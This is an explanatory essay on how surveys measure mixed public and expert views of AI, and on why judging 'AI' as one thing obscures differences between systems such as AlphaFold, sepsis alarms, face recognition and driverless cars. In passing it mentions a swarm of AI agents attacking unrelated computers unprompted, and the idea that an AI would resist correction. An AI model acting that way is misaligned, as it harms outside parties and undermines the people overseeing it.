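Suppose three people tell Pew that they are equally concerned and excited about AI. A nurse thinks it will catch cancers early but also ruin her profession. A shopkeeper finds it mildly interesting and mildly creepy. The third person has never thought about it and wants to end the call. Only the nurse is ambivalent in the strict sense of having strong positive and strong negative views of the same thing, but a single scale from bad to good puts all three in the same place.

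A researcher can tell these three people apart by using two scales, one for hopes and one for fears. The nurse scores high on both, the shopkeeper scores low on both, and the third person can answer "don't know" on both. The psychologists Astrid Schepman and Paul Rodway published a questionnaire built this way in 2020. According to the summary of their work in *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026), positive and negative attitudes to AI can exist side by side, and one is not simply the reverse of the other.

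Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, measured opinion both ways. They surveyed 2,002 British adults online in December 2025 for the Oxford Internet Institute. In answer to separate questions, 77.3% agreed that they felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of AI chatbots, and 69.6% agreed that they felt worried about the potential risks. Many people must have agreed with both. Even if every one of the 22.7% who were not enthusiastic was worried, the rest of the worried people must have come from among the enthusiasts:

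77.3% + 69.6% − 100% = 46.9%

That is the smallest overlap the figures allow. If enthusiasm had no connection with worry, the overlap would be about 54%. The true figure is probably a little lower than that, because people who use chatbots every week were both more enthusiastic and less worried than the rest. (The anonymised answers are public, so anyone can count the exact number.)

The same people also placed themselves on a slider from 0 (more harms than benefits) to 100 (more benefits than harms). The average was 56.7, which suggests that the British are mildly in favour of chatbots but doesn't show that about half of the sample had both hopes and worries.

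Only 35.3% strongly agreed that they were enthusiastic, and only 30.8% strongly agreed that they were worried. These groups are small enough that they may not overlap at all. So we know from the survey that mixed views are common, but not whether many people are torn in the way the nurse is.

The sample is a bigger problem. Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take surveys. They matched the sample to the country by age, gender and region, but could not match it for interest in technology. Of their respondents, 92.7% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 survey that Ipsos did for the BBC. This matters because weekly chatbot users scored almost 19 points higher on the slider than other people of the same age, gender, education and politics.

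About 68% of the sample used chatbots weekly, compared with the 35% Ipsos found. If weekly use raises a person's score by 18.9 points on average, the extra users raised the sample's average by about 6 points (0.33 × 18.9). A rough correction for this lowers the average from 56.7 to about 50, which eliminates the mild approval.

The guaranteed overlap is smaller in other data too. Enock and Margetts cite the 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which 63% of the British public considered large language models beneficial and 47% were concerned about them, so at least 10% must have held both views. Some people in Britain clearly have mixed views of AI, but 47% is not a reliable national figure for how many do.

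Letting people tick every word that describes their feelings also avoids forcing them onto one scale. When YouGov (2026) did this with 1,099 Americans in the spring, respondents most often chose "cautious" (54%), followed by "concerned" (47%) and "skeptical" (38%). Many chose more than one word, since these shares add up to well over 100%. "Cautious" describes how someone intends to behave and doesn't commit them to a forecast, so people who are glad to have AI could choose it too.

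In the British survey, using AI seemed to make people less worried, since the odds of being worried were about a third as high among weekly users as among everyone else. But Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 48% of Americans who use AI daily are worried about it, compared with half of all Americans. The questions may explain the difference. The British question was about chatbots, which weekly users know well, while Americans who say they are worried about "AI" might be thinking of their jobs or autonomous weapons, and a helpful chatbot does nothing to reassure them about those. Anger about AI has also spread, from 19% of Americans in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, according to Rutgers.

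### What people want done

People who worry about AI don't all want the same policy. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reported on a poll in September, led with the finding that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. A Quinnipiac poll the same month offered four options for what American AI companies should do. In that poll, 30% of respondents wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

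When pollsters ask only about the current pace of AI development, the share of people who say it is too fast is stable. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September survey by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. 64% said AI was developing too quickly, a quarter said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) had found 63%, 19% and 2% in February, with another 16% not sure. Fewer people in Pew's survey said the pace was about right or too slow, but almost the same share said it was too fast, so the majority is unlikely to consist of people with no opinion who picked the first answer they heard.

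Support for a pause is much less stable. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, more than twice the 30% in Quinnipiac's poll. The institute wrote the 2023 pause letter, so it has an interest in a high number, but the design of the question can explain much of the gap. Nearly three-quarters of its respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development, so more than a third must have supported both policies, even though the two are incompatible. These people would probably welcome either one. Quinnipiac made its respondents choose between the two, and more of them chose slow, regulated development than a pause.

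An advocate could use either survey to claim public support for or against a pause. Quinnipiac's question is the better guide for legislators, because they have to choose between a pause and other measures.

The polls also show roughly how many Americans hold either extreme position. People who hold the extinction position would presumably choose to stop, so at most about 30% of Americans hold it. The true share is probably well below that, since the option lets companies start again once their systems can be evaluated, and MIRI thinks that would take generations. People who hold the rescue position should think AI is developing too slowly, as 2% said in Pew's poll and 8% in AP-NORC's. A few more might be satisfied with the present speed, which is already very fast.

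In a Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans said they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Roser concludes from this that most Americans believe there is such a risk, which is fair as long as "a risk" can be small. Almost half of the 73% were only "somewhat" concerned, and most parents are at least somewhat concerned about car crashes without expecting one. When Quinnipiac asked the same people which worried them more, 52% named humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% named AI agents doing harm on their own.

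By contrast, large majorities support regulating AI, however pollsters ask. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of both parties. In Rutgers's poll, 59% favored strict regulation because of the risks, and 25% favored minimal regulation to promote innovation. Respondents to that question had to choose between safety and progress, which probably explains why its majority is the smallest of the three. CBS News (2026) found in March that more Americans wanted government policy to restrict the use of AI than to promote it.

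People may want strict rules on AI because they fear the technology or because they distrust the companies that build it. In the September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. Gallup found that 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should decide how advanced AI develops, the companies that build it came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientists. Someone who distrusts these companies might want strict rules even if they expect AI to remain an ordinary product and never become superintelligent.

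### Views by use

In a 2025 survey, Pew asked Americans how much of a role AI should play in particular tasks. About three-quarters wanted it to play at least a small role in forecasting the weather, and about two-thirds in developing new medicines. But about two-thirds wanted it to play no role in judging whether two people could fall in love. Many people must therefore have supported using AI to develop medicines but not to judge romantic matches. Half the respondents were more concerned than excited about AI in general, and many of these people must still have wanted it to help forecast the weather.

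*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies published since 2011, found the same pattern in other countries. People tend to support AI when it helps a professional do more, as in medical diagnosis, and to resist it when it replaces human judgement or threatens people's rights, as in surveillance. The institution using it also matters. A patient who trusts her hospital will be more willing to trust its software, and a man who has been wrongly stopped by the police will probably not trust theirs, even if the two programs recognise patterns in much the same way.

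Even so, the largest group of studies in the review, 99 of them, concerned AI in general, so researchers have often asked people to judge "AI" without saying what it is. Hardly any of the researchers asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), the kind of AI that Andreessen and Yudkowsky disagree over. AGI is a loose term for AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the March edition of the same poll, found that a growing number of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in education, but that Americans were divided about its effect on health care.

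People's general attitudes to AI still affect their answers about specific uses. CBS News found in its March survey that people who would not want AI to handle their finances or drive their taxi were also more likely to say that the military should not use it to analyse intelligence. Those three jobs have little in common apart from AI, so some people evidently carry one feeling from use to use, as the affect heuristic predicts. But a general dislike of AI can make someone slightly less favourable to every use and still leave them preferring some uses to others. Most people seem to judge a use by both their feeling about AI and their opinion of the job in question.

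### Values in 24 countries

Flanders and Nungsari tested whether AI divides people into camps, as religion and abortion sometimes do. If it did, people's other values would predict their opinion of AI. They used provisional data from the latest World Values Survey, which asked 40,960 people in 24 countries whether AI is good or bad for humanity. They sorted the respondents into eleven groups by their values and social position, such as how religious they were and how much they trusted institutions, without using their opinions about AI. They then looked at what each group thought of AI.

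Most of the disagreement about AI was between people with similar values. The share with a positive view of AI ranged from 49.1% in the least favourable group to 62.2% in the most favourable. If you knew only which group someone belonged to, you could correctly guess whether they had a positive view 51% of the time in the first group and 62% in the second, which is not much better than tossing a coin.

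The best single predictor was optimism about science and technology, which was among the leading predictors in every country. This is unsurprising, because believing that science improves life overlaps with having a good opinion of AI. Other values were related to opinions of AI in different ways in different groups. Among people whom Flanders and Nungsari call secular moderate pluralists, those who relied more on secular reasoning liked AI more. Among "institution-trusting civic joiners", those who did so seemed to like it less, although this evidence is weaker. The most religious and traditional set of countries had the highest average opinion of AI, which does not fit the idea that traditional societies are hostile to technology.

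The World Values Survey also shows that American pessimism about AI is not universal. About half or more of every group had a favourable opinion of AI, while only 17% of Americans told Annenberg that they expected it to be good for their country. The two surveys' questions differ too much for a direct comparison.

People might still form camps around AI itself that cut across older values, as the argument between the "ethics" and "safety" researchers did. To show that such camps are distinct, a researcher would have to find few people in between, and the many mixed answers suggest that there are plenty. Flanders and Nungsari mention a 2024 study by Shum and Lau that grouped people by their answers about AI and found enthusiasts, sceptics and a third group of the undecided. Groups formed this way are bound to differ in their opinions about AI, so finding them doesn't show that the public is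 divided into camps.

### What AI researchers thought in 2023

If the public has mixed views only because it knows little about AI, the people who study AI should be more clearly divided. The largest survey to test this, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), is now dated. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals.

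Each researcher surveyed had to divide 100% among five outcomes that might follow if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The outcomes ranged from extremely good, such as rapid growth in human flourishing, to extremely bad, such as extinction. This is much better than asking researchers whether they are optimists, because someone can expect a good result and still fear a terrible one.

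Many researchers saw a real chance of both very good and very bad outcomes. Good outcomes seemed more likely than bad ones to 68.3% of them, but 48% of these optimists, or about a third of everyone surveyed, still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. A journalist could call a researcher who puts 60% on good outcomes and 5% on extinction either a booster or a doomer, depending on which number he heard.

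When Grace and colleagues asked the researchers directly about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, between 38% and 51% gave it at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording. That is too many to dismiss the 5% figure as a polite way of saying "no". But people sometimes give small round numbers to things they have hardly considered, and these researchers were experts in building AI, not in forecasting. Their answers are better evidence of how unsure the profession was than of the real danger.

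Wording mattered even more for dates. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when unaided machines would outperform people at every task, and their combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. They asked others when machines could fully take over every occupation, and the even-chance date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that is better at every task should be able to do every job, yet the second date was 69 years later. Experts, like everyone else, seem to work out a forecast from the question rather than have one ready.

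The researchers were also split over speed. About 35% thought slower progress would be best for humanity over the following five years, 38% preferred faster progress and 27% preferred the current pace. They agreed far more about risks that don't require superintelligence. More than half thought substantial or extreme concern was justified about six scenarios, including false information, authoritarian control and worsening inequality. Many of the researchers were worried about both present harms and extinction, though newspapers that year described a quarrel between people who feared one and people who feared the other.

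About 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and those with strong feelings may have been more willing to answer. The survey's age is now a bigger limitation. Frontier models in 2023 could not do a programmer's day's work, and a researcher who estimated about 2047 then might well give a different year today.

### Newer surveys of experts

Between August and October 2024, Pew put the same questions to AI experts and the public in the United States. It surveyed 1,013 people who had written for or spoken at AI conferences and more than 5,000 ordinary adults, and published the comparison in April 2025 as *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*.

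| Opinion in Pew's 2024 surveys | Adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
| More excited than concerned | 11% | 47% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More worried that government will regulate too little than too much | 58% | 56% |

The public and the experts are far apart on the first three questions, and not only because the experts know more about what AI can do. The experts also have well-paid jobs in a growing industry, and a woman who answers phones in a call centre can be right that AI threatens her income without knowing how it works. The two groups agree on the last question. Although experts were three times as likely to be excited as concerned, most of them still thought weak regulation was the greater danger.

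Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to be good for the country. Enock and Margetts found a smaller gender gap among the British public, where men scored about 7 points higher on the slider than women with similar habits and backgrounds.

In a survey of 475 people, mostly academics, about 70% opposed halting research on AGI until people could fully control it. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published the results in March 2025 in a report on the future of the field. The opposition to a halt may have more to do with timing than with confidence that control will be possible. About three-quarters of respondents doubted that larger versions of existing methods would lead to AGI, and someone who thinks AGI is far off has little reason to stop work on it today. They answered before AI started to write most of the code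 at the companies that build it, so some may have since changed their minds about how far off AGI is, and therefore about a halt.

Since then, the clearest sign of opinion inside the industry has been *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' petition of July 2026. However, its signatures show only who agreed with it, not what share of their colleagues would have refused to sign.

### Two clusters of experts

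The best evidence that experts form two camps comes from Severin Field's *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field surveyed 111 AI experts about common arguments for and against AI safety research and about how well they knew the field's main ideas. Their answers fell into two clusters. Experts in one saw AI as a controllable tool, and experts in the other saw it as an uncontrollable agent.

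The same disagreement separates Andreessen from MIRI, and Field found it among people who are mostly not famous for either view. This suggests that journalists alone did not create the two-sided story. On the question of control, some experts may well see AI as a tool and ask who controls it, while others see it as an agent and ask what its goals are. If so, each group will find many of the other's arguments irrelevant.

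Yet 78% of all the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Unless the "tool" cluster was very small, many of its members must have agreed. They could believe that AI will remain controllable and still want their colleagues to check.

The two groups should also be treated with caution because the survey had only 111 respondents, and replacing a few dozen of them could move or blur the boundary. Clustering methods can also split a smooth spread of opinion in two, so a larger survey would need to show that few researchers hold views in the middle. Grace and colleagues did not find this when they asked for probabilities. Both results can be right, because a researcher may feel strongly that AI is a tool and still put the chance that she is mistaken at 5%.

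Field also found that only 21% of the experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for MIRI's point that a machine with almost any goal would resist correction. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. He takes this as a sign that explaining the basic concepts would help. It might, if experts are unconcerned because they have never met the arguments. But they may also be unfamiliar with the arguments because they find the whole subject far-fetched and so don't read about it. A survey taken at one moment can't show which explanation is right. To find out, one would have to explain the argument to a random half of a group of sceptical researchers and see whether they became more worried than the others.

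## What is lost when AI is treated as one thing?

The phrase "artificial intelligence" comes from a grant application that John McCarthy and three colleagues wrote for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College. They hoped to work on programming languages, artificial neurons and machines that improve themselves, among other things. Emily Bender, the linguist who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", argues that the phrase was a marketing term from the start. Bender (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence* that McCarthy's group needed one name for a mixed set of problems and wanted to keep its distance from the neighbouring field of cybernetics.

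The term "AI" now covers programs that predict the shapes of proteins, choose chess moves, transcribe speech, recommend products, match photographs of the same person and write text. Bender thinks that grouping them helps to sell them, because a single thing that did all these jobs would seem able to learn anything. She writes that they are actually separate systems built for separate purposes, even if some share components.

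In *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a world where people have only one word, "vehicle", for cars, bikes, buses and spacecraft (reprinted in Spike, 2024, *Professor Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor Explain AI*). People there argue furiously about whether vehicles harm the environment, without noticing that one side means bikes and the other means trucks. When engineers build a better rocket, the news reports that vehicles have become faster, and customers ring their car dealers to ask about the new models. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a chatbot and the software a bank uses to assess loans differ just as much in how they work, who uses them and how they fail.

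They suggest smaller categories, such as "generative AI", which produces text or pictures, and "predictive AI", which forecasts things like crime or a job applicant's performance. They doubt that predictive AI will ever work, because human behaviour is hard to forecast. But smaller categories can mislead too. A hospital alarm that warns of dangerous infections also makes predictions, but it predicts illness rather than behaviour, so a good argument against hiring software hardly applies to it.

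The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* notes that people who talk about "AI" often mean only large language models. Someone who says in conversation that she is against AI may be thinking of a chatbot that annoyed her, and have no opinion about AI used to study proteins.

The broad term "AI" is still useful for some purposes. An engineer planning the electricity supply for data centres can add up the power their computers use without knowing what each one does. But to judge whether a system does more good than harm, you have to know which system it is.

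### Five systems

Five examples show how much the answer can vary.

| System | Who gains | Who gets hurt | Can people undo a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure prediction | Biologists, and perhaps patients later | Researchers who rely on a wrong structure | Usually, with an experiment |
| Epic's sepsis alarm | Patients who get treatment sooner | Patients it misses, and staff who answer false alarms | A false alarm, yes; a missed case, not always |
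| Police face recognition | Victims of crime and the police | Innocent people who look like a suspect | Only partly |
| Driverless cars | Passengers and other road users | People the cars hit, and drivers who lose work | A software fault, yes; an injury, often not |
| General-purpose chatbot or agent | Almost anyone with a use for it | Users who trust a wrong answer, and strangers whom others use it against | It depends on the task |

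A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years and cost about $100,000. AlphaFold 2, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the order of the molecules in the chain. More than 3 million researchers have used its free database of over 200 million predictions, according to the program's makers (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, *AlphaFold*, 2025).

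*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) compares proteins whose shape was unknown before AlphaFold with proteins whose shape scientists had already found, since only the first group gained much new information. Basic research on the first group grew by 15% to 40% relative to the second. Hill and Stein found no sign yet that drug developers had turned to these proteins. Laboratories also kept finding shapes by experiment at almost the same rate as before, often starting from a prediction. According to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026), more than half of the new experimental structures without a similar known structure used an AlphaFold template by the end of the study.

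Another analysis sounds more impressive. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found that researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted experimental structures at a 45% to 49% higher rate. But if AlphaFold had made so many people so much faster, the total should have risen too. The most productive researchers may simply have been the ones who adopted it. (The Innovation Growth Lab, which published the analysis, discloses that Google DeepMind supported the work but had no control over it.)

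AlphaFold makes mistakes, even when its confidence score is very high. The paper *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* advises scientists to check the program's predictions. In *Response to Forker et al*, one team acknowledges that it published a model with part of a protein in the wrong orientation, an error its own laboratory tests had missed. Nobody was hurt, and other researchers corrected the model with an experimental structure.

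Some other biological programs are more dangerous. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* distinguishes structure predictors like AlphaFold 2 from design tools, which could help someone create a new virus. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an assessment of 57 advanced tools that rated 13 as a high concern and 15 as needing case-by-case review. The other 29, about half, were in neither group, so even "AI for biology" is too broad a category to judge as a whole.

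**Epic's sepsis alarm.** In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, offers hospitals an alarm that updates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes.

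The first version of the Epic sepsis model performed poorly. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers 145,885 visits to two American emergency departments in 2023. The alarm caught 14.7% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window. The median warning came 0 minutes before the sepsis, so about half of the warnings gave no advance notice.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. They measured how often each version ranked a patient who developed sepsis above one who did not, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84, depending on the hospital, and the new one between 0.82 and 0.92. But false alarms remained common. When the new version was set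 to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop it within 12 hours.

It is less certain whether the alarm saves lives. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) reports that after doctors in one health system began to see the alarm, 1.21% of patients died, compared with an expected 1.82% without it. Over 14,254 hospital stays, that is about 87 fewer deaths. But the expected figure came from a statistical model, not from a randomly chosen group of patients without the alarm. Sepsis also became rarer in those months, a decline that Wong and colleagues did not see at their hospitals, so the patients may have been healthier to begin with.

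A randomised trial gives firmer evidence of a smaller benefit. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, assigned 598 emergency patients to ordinary care or to care with a sepsis warning. Patients in the warning group typically got antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours in the ordinary care group. The warning also went to a pharmacist, who may have contributed to the improvement.

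Police use face recognition to check people walking past a camera against a list of wanted people, or to search a large collection of photos for faces similar to one in a picture from a crime. London's Metropolitan Police credited the first method with more than 900 arrests in the year to September 2025. In *Facial Recognition Technology and False Arrest* (2026), CaraComp, which sells such software, describes a trial in Western Australia that scanned 1.38 million faces and produced nine wrong alerts, about one for every 150,000 faces. A person reviewed each alert. Judging the trial also requires the number of correct alerts, because nine mistakes would be a good result in 2,000 alerts but not in 20.

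Searching a large collection raises a different problem, because the software looks for the most similar faces whether or not the culprit is in the collection, and a larger collection contains more lookalikes. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counts over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in recent years. The real number is probably higher, since people who never learn that software picked them out can't complain about it.

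A Tennessee woman who spent six months in jail alleges that North Dakota police treated a false facial recognition match as sufficient grounds for her arrest and had no other evidence (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes an innocent man whose arrest cost him $45,000 and led a court to separate him from his daughter. A judge later ordered the case erased from the records, but a police report remained.

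**Driverless cars.** Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Over about 127 million miles up to September 2025, it reports roughly 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Waymo made the comparison itself, but the difference is large. The figures can't yet show much about deaths. American drivers cause a little over one death per 100 million miles, so they would be expected to cause only one or two over that distance.

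Waymo's record covers only Waymo's cars. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from another company, Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, later ended the taxi project. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its own software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Cars that run the same software share its faults, but the company can fix every car with one update.

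**General-purpose chatbots and agents** are the hardest to profile because their benefits and harms depend on what people do with them. The kind of model that writes code for AI companies also powered the swarm of agents that attacked unrelated computers.

Success at one task also doesn't reliably predict success at another. The Yale Review describes an experiment in which researchers at Apple gave language models simple arithmetic problems with an irrelevant detail added, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. Every model tested did substantially worse than on the original problems. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a hospital still can't infer from a model's skill at programming that it will help doctors. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine studies of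 AI that doctors or nurses used in their work. Only one tested a language model, with 50 doctors, and it found no improvement in their diagnostic reasoning. That model is now several generations old, so a hospital will have to run a new trial to find out whether a current one helps.

### The price of a single verdict

Suppose a government has to decide about three AI systems and can measure the net value of each, meaning all its benefits minus all its harms. The first is worth +9, the second −5 and the third +1. It has three options:

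- Adopt all three: 9 − 5 + 1 = 5
- Ban all three: 0
- Choose case by case, and reject only the second: 9 + 1 = 10

The best blanket rule, adopting every system, gives 5, while choosing among the systems gives 10. The government should therefore be willing to pay up to 5 for the inspectors, trials and paperwork it needs to tell the systems apart. If these cost 6, it would do better to adopt everything.

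In general, the value of telling systems apart equals the total value of the good ones or the total harm of the bad ones, whichever is smaller. Here the good ones are worth 10 and the bad one does 5 of harm, so telling them apart is worth 5. If the bad one did 50 of harm, the best blanket rule would be a ban, and choosing between systems would preserve the 10 that the ban would lose.

Someone who believes that AI does almost no harm, or almost no good, has little reason to make careful distinctions. Those distinctions are most useful to people who believe it does a lot of both.

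Real inspectors make mistakes. Suppose they judge each system correctly with probability *p*. The government then gets, on average:

10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 15*p* − 5

With inspectors who are right 80% of the time, this comes to 7, so inspecting adds only 2 to what the government would get by adopting everything. If the inspectors are right less than two-thirds of the time, the government would do better without them. Case-by-case policy therefore needs good evidence about each system, and the two versions of Epic's alarm show how hard that can be to get. Hospitals had been using the first version for years before independent researchers found out how badly it performed.

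A ban on all three systems loses the 10 that the good ones would have provided. A country that banned "AI" because of wrongful arrests would also take AlphaFold, which had no part in those arrests, away from its biologists.

The harm from adopting everything is less visible because the total of 5 looks like a success. A minister could point to that total when someone complains about the second system, but the first system would be worth 9 without the second, so its success is no reason to put up with the harm. The sum also hides who is harmed, since a laboratory finding the shape of a protein does not compensate the man in Florida for the $45,000 he lost.

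Treating AI as one thing can also lead people to apply evidence about one system to another. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes TREWS, a sepsis alarm that is a rival to Epic's. Among patients it flagged, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff acted on the alert within three hours than when they did not. A hospital manager who read that "AI reduces sepsis deaths" could have bought the first version of Epic's alarm, which missed two-thirds of cases in one independent test. A manager who remembers that test could just as easily reject Epic's second version, which is much better. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

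Even when two hospitals use the same alarm, evidence from one doesn't reliably apply to the other. To catch 60% of cases, Wong and colleagues had to set the second version to go off at a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory, a group of hospitals in Georgia. If the Michigan hospital had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many patients with sepsis.

It is easy to make the same mistake about face recognition. The low error rate in Western Australia comes from scanning passers-by and having a person review each alert. We can infer very little from it about how often a detective would be wrong after searching millions of photographs and arresting the first person on the list.

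### When one model has many uses

All of this assumes that a government can accept one AI system and reject another, which general-purpose models make much harder. Bender's claim that AI systems are separate and built for a purpose is true of a protein predictor or a face matcher. She could count producing text as a language model's purpose, but text can be a bedtime story, a computer program or instructions for growing a virus, so you can infer little about the consequences from that purpose.

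The same three numbers could also describe three uses of a single model. Teaching mathematics is worth +9, fraud −5 and writing up meetings +1. If the company that owns the model can't separate the uses, releasing it gives a total of 5 and withholding it gives 0. The company can't get the 10 that would come from allowing only the two good uses, however carefully anyone studies them. If fraud were worth −15, releasing the model would give −5, and the company should withhold it even though two of its three uses are good.

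Companies do try to separate the uses, mostly with filters that refuse harmful requests. Suppose a filter stops 80% of the fraud but also blocks 10% of the good uses by mistake. The result is:

0.9 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 8

Filters recover most of what the company lost when the uses were inseparable, but they work best when the model stays on the company's own computers. If the company publishes the model's weights, anyone can download a copy and try to remove the safeguards. The company can't get the copies back, so a mistake about the model's value becomes very hard to correct.

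Some controls can sit outside the model. GovAI suggests requiring companies that make DNA for customers to screen orders. A biology student could then learn how viruses work from a chatbot, while a would-be terrorist with the same knowledge would still have trouble getting the materials. Screening orders helps separate the two uses even if both people asked the chatbot the same questions.

Adding up separate values can also fail because systems interact. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build frontier models, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that an AI agent combined with a specialised biological program may have abilities that are not apparent when either is tested alone. A design tool that only an expert can operate is less of a threat than the same tool with an agent that operates it for a beginner. An inspector could correctly approve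 the tool and the agent separately and still miss the danger of combining them.

The swarm attack shows another limit of judging AI by its use. Nobody had asked for the attack, so a list of permitted and forbidden uses would not have covered it. Similar agents could pose the same danger again while doing an innocent task. If that danger could be catastrophic, numbers like 9 and −5 are no longer much help.

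People sometimes have to make a single decision about a whole model, which is a serious objection to judging AI only by its uses. But it does not justify a single stance on all AI. Hospitals could still use a sepsis alarm if one dangerous frontier model were kept off the market.

### Model, product, use and user

People can judge AI at four levels, each with its own dangers. The model is the trained program. The product is what a customer gets, including the model, its settings and filters, and the way it presents results. The use is the job people give the product, and the user is the person or organisation that gives it that job.

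| Level | Dangers that belong there | Who can do most about them |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous skills, harmful behaviour that nobody asked for, worse accuracy for some groups of people | The developer |
| Product | Weak filters, badly chosen settings, floods of false alarms | The seller, and the buyer who sets it up |
| Use | Harm that occurs even when the product works perfectly | Legislators, and the institution that chooses the use |
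| User | Fraud, carelessness, trusting a result without checking it | Employers, police and courts |

The sepsis alarm shows why it helps to separate the first two levels. Epic's second version was a better model than the first, but a hospital that picks the wrong setting can still have a bad product. Taj and colleagues conclude that the benefit of such systems seems to depend as much on who receives the alerts and how they respond as on how well the model distinguishes patients with sepsis from those without it.

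Mass surveillance is the clearest example of a danger that comes from how AI is used. In *Start reading the AI Snake Oil book online*, Narayanan and Kapoor give it as their example of AI that is harmful even if it works well. A government that wants to know who attended a protest can do more damage with accurate face recognition than with a version that often misidentifies people. Guariglia (2025), an analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, goes further. In *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, he argues that face recognition is too dangerous for the police to use at all, however accurate it becomes. A lower error rate would not answer his argument, though one could still disagree with him, perhaps because face recognition helps to solve crimes.

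The police who used facial recognition are mostly responsible for the wrongful arrests. McConvey (2026) explains in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* that a match should be only a lead, which officers then have to investigate. If a detective had spent an afternoon checking where the suspect was on the day of the crime, a wrong match would not have put someone in jail for six months.

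One technology can go wrong at several levels at once. In November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales reported on facial recognition searches of stored photographs. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays a Guardian article, the inspectors found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, which is a fault in the model. The police had also kept photographs they should have deleted, a fault in how they had set up the product. Some officers uploaded blurred pictures, and some investigators did not know that a match was not evidence, which are faults of the users.

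A remedy at one level may do nothing at another. Better training would stop some officers from arresting people based on a match, but it would not make the algorithm fairer. A fairer algorithm would still give bad results with a blurred picture. Even if the police had fixed every fault on the inspectors' list, people could still reasonably disagree about whether the police should be searching those photographs at all.

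The boundaries between the levels also move as AI changes. A person who asks a chatbot for a letter and reads it before sending it can catch most of the mistakes and is largely responsible for the letter's effects. If she gives an agent a goal and goes to bed, she has much less chance to stop it, so more depends on the model and the limits the product puts on it. Rules that put all the blame on the user therefore make less sense for agents than for chatbots.

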